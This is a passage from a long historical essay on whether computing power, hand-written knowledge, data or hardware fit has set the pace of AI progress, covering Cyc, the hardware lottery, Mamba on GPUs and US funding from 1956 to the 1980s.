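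McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is by definition a device for reducing it. He predicted that master-level chess would take "more than just improving the present methods of searching trees", and expected programs to need general patterns of position and play. Newell and Simon, two other founders of the field, also thought brute-force chess unpromising in the mid-1970s. Deep Thought's win over a grandmaster in 1988 showed that all three had underestimated search.

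Complexity theory later described the explosion more exactly. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* that researchers found NP-complete problems, or harder ones, nearly everywhere they looked in planning, learning and reasoning. The time that known general methods need for such problems grows exponentially with the size of the problem. No method then known could therefore solve every case quickly, but the cases that matter in practice might still be solved quickly. As McCarthy noted, people often solve such problems much faster than the general methods guarantee.

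Lighthill took his argument too far when he applied it to learning. He wrote that the recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and that a machine could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, like the ten digits. This would be true of a program that had to try every combination of settings. A network with a thousand weights that can each take ten values has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, but training finds a good one by small adjustments instead of trying them all. McCarthy reported that by the 1990s speech recognition was good enough for United Airlines to let callers speak flight numbers and city names.

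Lighthill also attributed some of the difficulties to hardware. His survey, reproduced in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, lists "limitations of computer power" among the reasons robots still worked in table-top worlds of coloured blocks. He was discouraged by how much computer time a robot needed to tell everyday objects apart. He agreed with Moravec that speed was a problem for vision, but he did not expect faster machines to solve it.

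### Knowledge as the source of power

In their physical symbol system hypothesis, Newell and Simon proposed that a digital computer has all the means it needs for intelligent action. It can represent objects, actions and relationships as structures of symbols and manipulate those structures. The hypothesis sets no minimum speed, so a researcher who accepted it in 1975 could reasonably look for the right symbols and rules instead of a faster machine. But Newell and Simon attributed the field's pace mainly to the modest scientific resources that had gone into it and to the labour of building each new system, rather than to ideas alone.

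Edward Feigenbaum led a Stanford group that built programs for scientists and doctors. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) argued that a program's power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of reasoning, so a program needs extensive knowledge even if its methods are weak.

His example was PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Its builders took MYCIN, an earlier program for infectious diseases, and removed its medical rules but kept its simple reasoning procedure. They then interviewed a lung specialist while working through 100 cases, and wrote down 55 if-then rules, none of which were in a textbook. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how closely the diagnoses had to match. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less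 than ten person-weeks of the engineers'. Because the reasoning procedure stayed the same while the rules changed, PUFF is good evidence that knowledge was the scarce input, at least for narrow expert tasks.

Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) quantifies what knowledge could save. It describes how Dendral, a Stanford program begun in 1965, worked out the structure of a molecule from its formula, C₂₀H₄₃N, and laboratory measurements.

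| Information added | Structures left to consider |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

They wrote that one could get the same benefit from hardware by waiting until perhaps 1995 and building a machine with 43 million processors, or could have gotten it in 1965 by talking to chemists.

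The comparison overstates the contribution of knowledge relative to hardware a little, because part of the reduction shown in the table came from additional data. The first four kinds of information together cut the list only by a factor of 40. The last one cut it by a factor of a million, and it combined rules with a second laboratory measurement of the molecule.

Programs of this kind also failed badly outside their specialities. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program diagnosing measles in a rusty ten-year-old car. McCarthy made the same criticism of MYCIN. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms and treatments but not patients, doctors or death, so the doctors who used it had to supply the common sense.

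### Cyc

Lenat began the Cyc project with Mary Shepherd in 1984 to put common sense into a computer by hand. He thought programs for learning and for understanding language had failed to grow because they lacked knowledge about the world, as Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC*. One of his later examples is the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the police, and that it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were replaced with "advocated". Grammar doesn't determine which group is meant, and Lenat thought word statistics wouldn't either.

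This left Lenat with a circular problem, since a program has to know a lot before it can learn by reading. His solution was to have people write about a million axioms, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is also peanut butter but half a table is not a table. He expected Cyc to then start learning from text by itself in the mid-1990s. Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that the team had written the million axioms by 1995, in a person-century of work. That is about 10,000 axioms per person per year, or 40 per working day.

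Cyc was a fair test of the knowledge view because Lenat and Feigenbaum had already proposed that intelligence needs no new reasoning methods and that the bottleneck was knowledge. If it failed, they could not blame a missing reasoning method. McCarthy disagreed with them. He wrote in 2007 that only "a few people" expected vast collections of facts to be enough, while most researchers thought the field needed new fundamental ideas. In his earlier reply to Lighthill, he had said that most researchers wanted better ways to represent knowledge before machines could acquire it for themselves.

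The results went against Lenat. In 1986 he had estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. After 40 years, Cyc had 30 million rules, had cost $200 million and had taken 2,000 person-years, but still showed no evidence of general intelligence, according to Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc*. The company behind Cyc was secretive, so outsiders could not examine the system closely. But Cyc had thirty times the million axioms that Lenat had thought would start it learning, so it did not fail because the team stopped too early. The result is evidence against the claim that hand-written knowledge is sufficient. It does not count against McCarthy's position, because Cyc may still have lacked the ideas he thought were needed.

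Some people still defend Cyc's aim. Gary Marcus argued in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that machines must somehow represent common sense and reason about it, even if nobody uses Cyc. Computing power also mattered to the project. The team gave up on finding every conclusion that follows from Cyc's axioms, partly for efficiency. A larger store of facts makes a blind search through them slower, as Lighthill had warned.

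### Hanson's selection argument

Hanson objected to Moravec that many researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because speed seemed to limit those fields. This is an argument about selection. If AI had ten fields, with three limited by computer speed and seven by missing knowledge, making computers a hundred times faster would advance only the three. A list of AI's successes would then accurately show that every one followed the speed of the machines, but it would contain no evidence about the other seven fields.

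The history of speech recognition partly supports Hanson. According to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, many of its methods came from statisticians, electrical engineers and information theorists, who often did not consider themselves AI researchers. But AI laboratories also worked on it. From 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to speech understanding, and Carnegie Mellon, one of the three main centres of AI, built two of the systems.

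One reply is that the belief in the primacy of knowledge was self-fulfilling, because researchers who think speed doesn't matter won't ask for faster computers and so never find out what those computers could do. Moravec thought this had happened, but he called it the minor reason AI lacked powerful machines and money the major one. Some researchers did ask. Before Lighthill's report, the AI group at Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC-10, the American machine that most of its counterparts in the United States used. The belief probably had more effect on what McCarthy's students worked on than on what the field could afford.

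A better reply comes from language understanding, one of the fields that seemed short of knowledge. Language models now handle sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators, and they learned to do so from text, without hand-written axioms. This learning takes a great deal of computation. If one instruction counts as one operation, the 7 × 10¹⁸ operations that trained the original transformer would have taken a 1-MIPS computer about 220,000 years. Writing 40 axioms a day was therefore sensible in 1984, because even someone who knew how to train such a model would have lacked the computing power to do it.

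Understanding language did depend on knowledge, as Lenat and Feigenbaum said, but the speed of computers determined how practical it was to acquire that knowledge automatically. Hanson's argument was sound in 1998, when Moravec had no evidence from fields like language understanding, but it is much weaker now.

### Data as a rival constraint

Systems that learn from examples also need a supply of them. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum quoted their colleague Mark Stefik, who thought much AI research had stalled and would be held back until there was "a sufficient corpus of knowledge" for experiments. He was right that something like this was missing, but the material that eventually filled the gap was mostly ordinary text and pictures that people had put online for other reasons.

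Hand-written rules need little data because the expert who supplies them has already learned from many cases. PUFF's builders could get 55 rules from 100 cases because a specialist who had seen patients for years told them what to look for. A program that learns without such a person needs many more cases. When researchers replaced hand-written rules with learning, they ran short of data instead of knowledge.

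How much this mattered depends on the field. In chess and Go, a program can play against itself, so a laboratory with enough computing power can make its own data. Photographs don't come with labels, so in the late 2000s ImageNet's builders had to pay large numbers of online workers to label its millions of pictures. Moravec expected data to be hardest to get in robotics, because a robot has to get information from the physical world itself, while an ordinary computer can rely on its users to do this.

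In language and vision since 2000, the main limit on progress could plausibly have been data rather than computing power, but the two are hard to separate. Large collections of text and pictures became available at about the time researchers began to use graphics chips, and each was of limited use without the other. Training a network of fixed size on ten times as much text takes ten times as many operations, so a laboratory with slow machines could not have used the whole web. If it had fast machines but only a small collection, it would have trained on the same examples repeatedly, with less benefit each time.

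The argument that data was the main shortage is weaker for the decades before 1990, because a 1-MIPS computer could not have processed much more data than researchers already had.

### How to tell the two views apart

If computing speed set the pace, people should have described many methods early that worked only once machines were fast enough. Searching ahead in chess is the best candidate, since Shannon described it in 1950 and Deep Blue used it to beat Kasparov in 1997. Neural networks are another, because their standard training procedure was widely known by the late 1980s and had its greatest successes after 2010. But speed was not the only improvement in either case, since chess programs also gained better pruning and evaluation in those years, and neural networks gained data.

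If ideas set the pace, there should be many methods that old machines could have run but that nobody had thought of. Modern chess software may be one example, since by one estimate Stockfish would match Deep Blue on a personal computer from 1994. PUFF may be another. Its 55 rules take so little computation that a mid-1960s machine could almost certainly have run them, but nobody had yet worked out how to interview a specialist and turn the answers into rules.

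Stockfish is the weaker candidate because its developers find improvements by having versions of the program play huge numbers of games against each other, which nobody could have afforded in 1994. An idea supports McCarthy's view only if it took few resources to find as well as to run. PUFF meets both conditions, since its builders needed only a specialist, 250 patient records and a program they already had, but it could only diagnose lung disease.

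## The view that hardware decided which ideas won

Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about whether AI needed faster computers, but both treated speed as a single quantity. Hooker focuses instead on which methods the available machines run well.

Her argument begins with the economics of chips. The first computers did one job each, because electronics were expensive and no software existed to switch them to another. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. It did, and microprocessors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. A company could spend years on a special-purpose design only for the next general-purpose chips to catch up with it, so few companies tried.

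Hooker's figures imply that general-purpose chips took longer to catch up with specialized ones than she suggests. A thousandfold rise in 30 years is a doubling every three years. At that rate, a twofold advantage disappears in about the time it takes to develop a chip, but a tenfold advantage lasts ten years. The size of the market probably mattered more. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million. Split among a million buyers, $50 million comes to $50 each, but if only a thousand research groups buy the chip, it comes to $50,000 each.

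AI researchers had no influence over chip design, so they came to treat hardware as "a sunk cost to work around". Hooker thinks this was rational for each of them, but it led the field to overlook how hardware affects which ideas succeed. An idea depends on several things at once and can fail if any one is missing. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837, but he had trouble getting precise enough parts, and other people rediscovered its principles a century later. When a researcher tries a good idea on an unsuitable machine, the bad result looks the same as one from a bad idea.

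### Memory traffic and matrix multiplication

Most computers keep their data in memory separate from the processor. The processor can't work on numbers faster than they arrive through the channel between the two, a limit engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician John von Neumann. The limit matters less when a program performs many operations on each number it fetches.

Take one layer of a neural network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and therefore a million weights. Running one example through it takes 2 million operations, two for each weight. At two bytes per number, the processor also has to fetch 2 million bytes of weights. If it handles 1,000 examples together, it can fetch each weight once and use it 1,000 times. The job is then a multiplication of two matrices (tables of numbers) with n = 1,000 rows and columns each:

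operations per byte = 2n³ ÷ (3n² × 2) = n ÷ 3

The 3n² counts the two matrices that the processor reads and the one that it writes.

| 1,000 examples through one layer | One at a time | All together |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Bytes moved | 2 billion | 6 million |
| Operations per byte | 1 | 333 |

An H100 GPU needs to do about 295 operations for each byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, according to *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026). It would reach only about 0.3% of its top speed if it processed the examples one at a time, but memory would no longer limit its speed if it processed them all together.

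Matrix multiplication also suits parallel chips because each of the million numbers in the result is a sum that doesn't depend on the others. A GPU can therefore work on thousands of them at once. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have also contained tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tensor core can multiply two 4 × 4 matrices in one tick of the chip's clock, which takes 64 multiplications and about as many additions.

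Hooker writes that the von Neumann bottleneck was "terribly ill-suited to matrix multiplies". This seems wrong for large matrices, because the bottleneck slows their multiplication less than almost any other computation, provided the processor has enough fast memory nearby to hold the numbers it reuses. Ordinary processors were slow at neural networks mainly because they did few operations at a time. GPUs have the bottleneck too, so they suit methods that use each number many times, but not every kind of neural network.

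### The delayed acceptance of neural networks

Hooker's main example is the long delay between the invention of modern neural networks and their success. She dates backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how much each weight contributed to a network's error, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Fukushima and Miyake described a deep convolutional network in 1982, and LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989. Deep networks won wide acceptance only about three decades after Fukushima and Miyake's design. Hooker blames hardware "in large part". Neural-network chips of the 1980s and 1990s had no consumer market to pay for them, and several special-purpose machines of the time were better suited to logic programs. The delay ended when researchers repurposed graphics chips that gamers had already paid for.

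The obvious alternative to the hardware explanation is that the old ideas lacked enough data. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* gives large datasets as a second reason why those ideas took so long to work. We can't tell from computer vision alone whether data or hardware mattered more, because the field's large datasets and GPUs arrived at about the same time.

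Machine translation is a better test, because large amounts of text were available well before neural networks took over. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google built a translation system in the 2000s from statistics on short sequences of words. By 2007 its language model had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Two researchers had already published a neural alternative, the encoder-decoder design, in 1997. In this design, one part of a network reads a sentence and another writes the translation. Another group had put a neural language model into a translation system by 2006. Neither idea gained much support until researchers had powerful GPUs. In 2013 Kalchbrenner and Blunsom revived the encoder-decoder, neural systems soon swept the annual translation contests, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016.

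A shortage of text can hardly explain the years from 2007 to 2013, at least for the languages with the most translated material. Hardware isn't the whole explanation either, since researchers also added important ideas after 2013, including attention, which lets a network look back at the most relevant words. But the case fits Hooker's view better than Moravec's. Faster general-purpose computers had helped the statistical systems for a decade. Those systems mostly looked up entries in huge tables, which takes very little arithmetic per byte. They therefore had much less to gain from GPUs than neural networks did, so the new hardware changed the ranking of the two methods.

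### Programming languages and capsule networks

Hooker makes a similar argument about software. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned Lisp or Prolog, which made logical rules easy to write but neural networks awkward. Most neural-network researchers worked in lower-level languages such as C++. She names Matlab, in 1992, as the first clearly suitable alternative.

Lisp is a weaker example than chips because McCarthy designed it in the late 1950s for symbolic AI, an approach researchers already preferred. A rival group could also write its own software for far less than a new chip would cost. Still, shared tools influence later researchers. Gururaja and colleagues (2023) interviewed natural language processing researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, and some remembered writing their own code for each project. As the field settled on a few shared packages, its methods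 became more alike because people chose what was easy to implement. Even the interviewees who most disliked the programming language Python used it for most of their work.

Capsule networks, which Sabour and colleagues introduced in 2017, show how hardware and software can together hold back an idea. An ordinary convolutional network detects eyes and mouths well but is poor at representing how they fit together or at recognising an upside-down face. A capsule is a small group of units that represents several properties of a part, such as its position and angle, as well as its presence. Capsules for parts then pass their output to the capsule for a larger object whose other parts are consistent with them.

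Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, found that these steps ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Engineers make these chips fast by writing kernels, routines they tune by hand for a few common operations. A new operation has no kernel, so a researcher may try to generate one with a compiler. When Barham and Isard tried this on a standard convolution, the result was still eight times slower than the hand-tuned kernel after an hour's search. Their best solution for capsules was to build them from existing operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

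Hooker cites this as evidence that chip designers have concentrated too much on matrix multiplication. Barham and Isard put much of the blame on compilers and programming languages, and their results support this. For one capsule routine, a compiler took about 17 minutes to produce code that beat a hand-tuned version on the same chip. Better software could remove part of the handicap without new hardware. Their results don't show whether capsule networks would have beaten convolutional ones if both had run equally well.

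### Luck or adaptation

One can accept Hooker's history but reject the implication of the word "lottery", that something quite different could have won on different machines. The opposing argument is that hardware determines only the form the winning idea takes. On this view, intelligence rests on a few general principles, chiefly that a large, loosely structured network learns by predicting its input, and every successful method adapts those principles to the available hardware. The brain has about as much power as an electric shaver, so it uses slow, sparse signals that travel repeatedly through the same circuits. A GPU has far more power but can only do dense arithmetic efficiently, so engineers use enormous matrices and many layers.

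The other half of the argument is that GPUs are designed as they are for a physical reason. Fetching data takes much more energy than arithmetic does. *The Hyperscale Lottery* (Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a small device uses 15 picojoules for each bit it fetches from outside the chip and 2 picojoules per operation. On those figures, fetching one byte (eight bits) takes as much energy as 60 operations. Any designer who keeps memory and arithmetic separate will therefore want programs that reuse each number many times, whether the customers are gamers or AI laboratories.

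This explains why chip designs have converged on matrix multiplication, but it doesn't show that they had to. Designers can also put the arithmetic inside the memory. In a chapter of *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), Paul Manea describes a proposed chip of this kind that, compared with a GPU, would cut the energy used by a transformer's attention step by a factor of up to 10,000 and the delay by a factor of up to 100. More than one kind of machine is physically possible, and money and existing software help decide which one people build. But even this proposed chip is meant to run transformers, which had already won on GPUs.

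Hooker also uses the brain as evidence, but for the opposite conclusion. Brains need far fewer labelled examples than neural networks and seem to learn through local changes instead of one procedure that adjusts every weight. She takes these differences as a sign that better methods may exist, while according to the adaptation argument they mostly result from different hardware. Nobody understands how the brain learns well enough to say which view is right.

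### How to judge an idea that lost

The main difficulty for Hooker is that an idea's failure on the available machines is not evidence that it was good. She admits that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) sensibly limits the claim, arguing that the hardware lottery affected which ideas became cheap and convenient enough to dominate, but did not prove that the alternatives to the transformer were better.

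Her historical cases are also a biased sample. Neural networks count as an idea that hardware held back because they later won. Her cases leave out ideas that never got suitable hardware, because nobody can tell which of those were better than the ideas that won and which were bad. The cases show that hardware can delay a good idea for decades, but not how often this happens.

Measured results don't settle the matter either. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how a method that becomes fashionable gets more follow-up research and tuning, which improve its scores. Part of the transformer's lead over any rival comes from years of such work.

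A more practical test is to run two forms of the same method on two kinds of machine. If the forms' ranking changes with the machine, hardware determines which one does better. Engineers have done something close to this with Mamba, a rival to the transformer.

### Whether today's chips hold back rivals to the transformer

Yazdanbakhsh (2025) points out in *Beyond Moore's Law* that a chip takes two to three years to develop, while AI methods can change within weeks or months. Designers therefore have to bet on methods that will still be in use years later, and matrix multiplication is the safest bet. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, he and Jan Wassenberg describe the resulting loop, in which methods built on matrix multiplication do well on the chips, companies respond by building more such chips, and other methods fall further behind. They also give the opposing case, that deep learning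 "won fair and square" because it kept improving with more computation.

The transformer suits GPUs well. Its attention step compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length, but the comparisons are independent and a GPU can do them as one matrix product. Mamba and a related family of methods called linear attention instead keep a fixed-size summary and update it after each token, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. But each update depends on the previous one, so a GPU that runs them in order leaves most of its circuits idle.

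Mamba's designers also wrote a parallel form that gives the same result with more arithmetic. Geens and colleagues compared the two forms in an 880-million-parameter model. They measured the speed of the update step on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and calculated the speed of the whole model on a small device serving one user at a time.

| First version of Mamba | Step by step | Parallel form |
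|---|---|---|
| Operations per token, update step | 66 million | 104 million |
| Tokens per second on an A100, update step | 585 | 18,002 |
| Tokens per second on a small device, whole model | 673 | 657 |

The form that takes 58% more operations is 31 times faster than the other on the A100, but slightly slower on the small device. This is good evidence that hardware can reverse the ranking of two forms of one method, though both perform the same computation.

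Mamba-2's designers changed the computation itself to make use of tensor cores, making all parts of the summary fade at a single rate instead of each at its own. Lahoti and colleagues write that this made training faster but reduced some of the model's expressive power. Over several generations, similar simplifications also left the Mamba family unable to tell whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of ones, which an older type of network can do with a single layer.

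In 2026 Lahoti and colleagues restored this ability in Mamba-3 with little extra computation, on ordinary GPUs. They also found that when Mamba generates text, it performs only about 2.5 operations per byte, less than 1% of what is needed to use an H100 fully. They used the idle capacity to do up to four times as many operations per step in about the same time. At 1.5 billion parameters, the resulting model scored 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer on average across a set of language tests. Language models of this size are small today, but at this size the hardware did not prevent an alternative from outperforming the transformer.

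Mamba-3's extra operations add almost no time on a data-centre chip that serves many users, but they slow down a small device, which has no idle capacity to absorb them. Geens and colleagues estimate that Mamba-3 takes 22% longer than Mamba-2 to process a prompt on such a device at 880 million parameters, and 48% longer at 15 million. They calculated these figures for a hypothetical chip, and the simpler of their two methods gives only about 13% for the larger model. Lahoti and colleagues also offer a version of Mamba-3 without the extra operations, and it still scored 0.6 points higher than the best earlier rival.

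The clearest evidence against lock-in comes from Nvidia. In *cuDNN Linear Attention*, its engineers Park, Cui and colleagues (2026) released tuned kernels for Mamba-2 and four other kinds of linear attention. For Mamba-2, the new code runs up to 15.9 times faster than one earlier package and up to 4.2 times faster than another. Several large models, including Kimi K3, the Qwen3.8 family and Nvidia's own Nemotron 3, already combine a few ordinary attention layers with many linear attention layers. So developers adopted these methods while the software for them was still much slower than it could be, and Nvidia followed. The speed-ups also show how misleading an early comparison can be, since the same method on the same chip may become several times faster once somebody tunes the code.

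Park and colleagues still had to turn the step-by-step updates into matrix products. They cut the text into chunks, process each chunk with matrix multiplications, and pass the summary from one chunk to the next. Transformers have to adapt too. According to *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026), engineers have had to redesign the attention step for Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia chips, because matrix multiplication has sped up more than the calculation of exponentials, which attention also needs. Today's chips therefore favour matrix multiplication much more than they favour the transformer, and a rival that engineers can rewrite as matrix products has a fair chance.

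Ideas that nobody can rewrite this way have not had a comparable test. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's sparse signals, cannot run the largest language models today. But people developed those models on GPUs and TPUs, so this failure is little evidence of what a method designed for neuromorphic chips could do. Finding out would take years of work on both the method and the chips, and few companies will pay for that while they keep getting better models from matrix multiplication.

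## How money, machines and research groups were distributed from 1956 to 2010

A few companies now pay for most AI hardware, but for decades the field's main funder was the US Defense Department, which at first supported only a few scattered projects. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched AI. Most of the money went to the academics' salaries, while companies such as IBM paid their own people. The first laboratories were tiny, according to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a National Research Council history. At MIT in 1957, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine in exchange for helping to supervise six graduate students. IBM might have become a large sponsor, but an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI.

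The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) increased the scale of funding. In 1961 it started a computing programme with $5.8 million, partly to find a use for a surplus Air Force computer. The programme became the Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962. The office funded the growth of AI research at MIT and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon. It began funding Stanford after McCarthy moved there in 1963, and the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1966.

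At MIT, the money came through Project MAC, which developed time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. This was roughly $770,000 a year, about a hundred times the cost of the Dartmouth workshop.

Nobody has published a full breakdown of early AI funding by laboratory. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh repeats a report that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and says most of ARPA's money went to MIT and Stanford. If both claims are right, these two universities received more than a quarter of the world's AI funding (over half of ARPA's share, which was itself over half). Carnegie Mellon caught up only in the 1970s.

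### Dependence on one funder

ARPA gave grants without formal competitive review and without requiring specific results. Its managers chose people they trusted, often ones they knew well. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of the computing office, had taught at MIT and gave it a great deal of money. He later returned there to run Project MAC, then went back to ARPA for a second term. Researchers could follow a problem for years without having to show it was useful. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, argues that this freedom was ARPA's essential contribution to AI.

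The arrangement was safe only as long as the funder stayed interested. If a funder has a one-in-ten chance each year of dropping a subject for good, a laboratory that depends on it alone has a 35% chance of still having its money after ten years. With two such funders, either of which would be enough, the chance is 58%. In practice a second funder helps less than this, because funders read the same critical reports and often lose interest together.

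American funding for machine translation largely ended after 1966, when a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA published a damning review. ARPA spent $3 million a year on speech recognition from 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, and planned a second five-year programme. One system, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, may have met the original goals, but nobody had fully worked out the tests beforehand, and some managers considered the programme a failure. ARPA cancelled the second five years. Speech recognition research survived because IBM continued to fund its own work.

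Dependence on one sponsor also gave researchers a reason to exaggerate. Haigh argues that because AI had almost nothing to sell in its first decades, its health depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvy (2018) describes American AI from 1956 to 1996 as two booms that each ended in a bust, and puts such promises at the centre of that history.

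### The Mansfield Amendment

Until the late 1960s, ARPA funded much of its AI research through larger programmes such as Project MAC, where few outsiders noticed it. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts became head of the computing office and gave AI its own budget line, divided into subprogrammes. This made the spending easier to see and question, just as opposition to the Vietnam War was making military funding at universities controversial.

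In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, as section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It barred the Defense Department from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The ban applied only to funds authorised by that act, which covered the 1970 budget year.

The department did apply it, and some projects lost their eligibility, according to GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970). A disqualified group could still keep its government-owned equipment for a while. Navy and Air Force officials told GAO that they planned to leave the equipment in place until somebody needed it elsewhere, or until it was clear that no other funder would take over the research.

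Congress relaxed the rule within a year. Under section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970), passed that October, a project needed only "a potential relationship" to a military function, and the Secretary of Defense decided whether it had one. Unlike the earlier rule, this one applied to defence funds authorised by any act. In section 205, Congress gave its opinion that the government should spend more on basic science and channel a larger share of that money through the civilian National Science Foundation, but the section did not move any money.

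Haigh dates the restriction to 1973 and links it to ARPA's renaming as DARPA, which Skinner puts in 1972. The rule Haigh describes closely matches the 1969 act, so 1973 is probably a mistake. The date matters because the strict rule was in force for one budget year, and a much weaker one had replaced it well before the supposed collapse of AI funding in the mid-1970s.

The amendment did not coincide with a cut in the part of the budget that included ARPA either. Congress authorised $450.2 million of research by the "Defense Agencies" for 1970 and $452.8 million for 1971. These figures are weak evidence about AI in particular, because they cover several agencies and are only authorisations.

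Still, the amendment seems to have had a lasting effect on how officials behaved. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* reports that some of the military's support for basic research declined swiftly, and that Roberts and his successors now had to justify AI by its immediate military use. Researchers had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results. But funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much".

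### The effects of the Lighthill report on funding

In Britain, Lighthill's critical survey of 1973 did more direct damage, though it was partly a result of the decision to cut funding. According to Haigh, the Science Research Council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. Because Britain had one leading laboratory and one main research council, it could lose much of the field through a single decision.

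In the United States, the Lighthill report prompted the Defense Department to set up a panel to assess DARPA's AI programme. The panel included some of the field's leading researchers and raised some of the same questions as the report. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director, drew on the panel's findings, and DARPA then moved money from robotics to research with a stated military purpose. SRI suffered most because it had committed itself heavily to robots. When the money for its robot project ran out, Peter Hart, one of the project's researchers, turned to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task.

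It is hard to say how much of this Lighthill caused. DARPA was demanding more practical work before his report, and Haigh considers it unclear whether an attack on one controversial laboratory led to a wider collapse, or whether one happened at all.

### Whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s

An "AI winter" is a period when funding for and interest in AI fall sharply. Many histories count two, and this account is still repeated. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates the first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980 and blames it on the failure of logic-based programs to cope with real-world problems.

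Haigh looked for evidence of this winter in the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART was the field's main channel for news and research abstracts.

| Year | SIGART members | Average growth per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | about 620 | |
| 1973 | 1,241 | about 19% |
| 1978 | about 3,500 | about 23% |

So the group grew slightly faster after Lighthill's report than before it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978, so AI's share of computing specialists was also rising. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became more common in books during the 1970s too, but this is weak evidence about research because critics of AI also use the phrase.

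SIGART's membership figures are good evidence against a general loss of interest, but they don't measure money. Anybody could join, and many members probably had no AI funding. If membership nearly triples while funding stays level, funding per member falls to about a third, and people applying for grants might feel as if they were in an AI winter.

The leading laboratories kept their influence even as the field's membership spread. At the main international AI conference in 1977, founders of the field, their students or their students' students gave at least six of the nine invited papers. MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon dominated the rest of the programme, although nearly 1,000 people had registered. Haigh suggests that people remember an AI winter because any cuts at DARPA hurt the most famous researchers most, and those researchers gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

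On balance, AI seems to have gained people during the 1970s, although its leading laboratories lost freedom. Edinburgh and SRI suffered real losses, but at the three largest American centres the conditions attached to the money changed much more than the amount.

### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

In the early 1980s, Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project to build computers for logical reasoning, partly so that people could talk to them in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program", as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). Britain responded to Japan's project with the Alvey programme, and the European Community with ESPRIT.

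DARPA announced its own Strategic Computing Program in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. The agency promised Congress three military applications: a computer assistant for pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a system for managing naval air battles. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* gives yearly figures for federal AI research funding, which readers can use to work out DARPA's share.

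| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| Basic research | 44 | 63 | 82 | 86 | 86 |
| DARPA's share of all federal AI research | 73% | 71% | 71% | 70% | 68% |

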